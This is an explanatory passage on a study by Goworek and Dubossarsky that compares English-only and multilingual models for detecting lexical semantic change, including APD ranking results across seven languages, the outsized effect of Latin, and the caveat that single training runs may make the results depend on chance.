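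They also checked whether the multilingual model made different mistakes, as one would expect if other languages had taught it something new about word senses. Its errors largely overlapped with those of the single-language models, and the overlap grew when the training sets were the same size.

Each model ranked words by how much their meaning had changed, using average pairwise distance (APD) on eight pairs of corpora in seven languages. The English-only model averaged a correlation of 0.668, the multilingual model 0.652 and XL-LEXEME 0.631. The English-only model came first in four of the eight tests, including those in Spanish and Chinese.

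Much of the lead over XL-LEXEME comes from Latin, where XL-LEXEME scored −0.035 and the English-only model 0.135. Without Latin, the averages are 0.744 and 0.726, too close to rank the models on so few words. The result is better evidence that English pairs are enough for a good ranking than that they are the best choice.

It is unclear why English training data work so well. The English pairs may be of higher quality, or it may help that XLM-R was originally trained on more English than any other language. Goworek and Dubossarsky found that models generally did better on languages with more text in their original training data, but they couldn't separate the effect of the amount of text from that of the quality of the pairs.

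Goworek and Dubossarsky trained each model only once, and some of their figures suggest that chance matters. On AM2iCo, their listed results average 62.9% for the multilingual model trained on 8,750 pairs, 66.4% for the English-only model, and 71.6% for the multilingual version that left out French. Leaving out French is unlikely to add almost 9 points by itself, so the particular pairs in the sample, or the training run, may have made a large difference. Repeating the training with several random samples would show how much of the English model's advantage remains.
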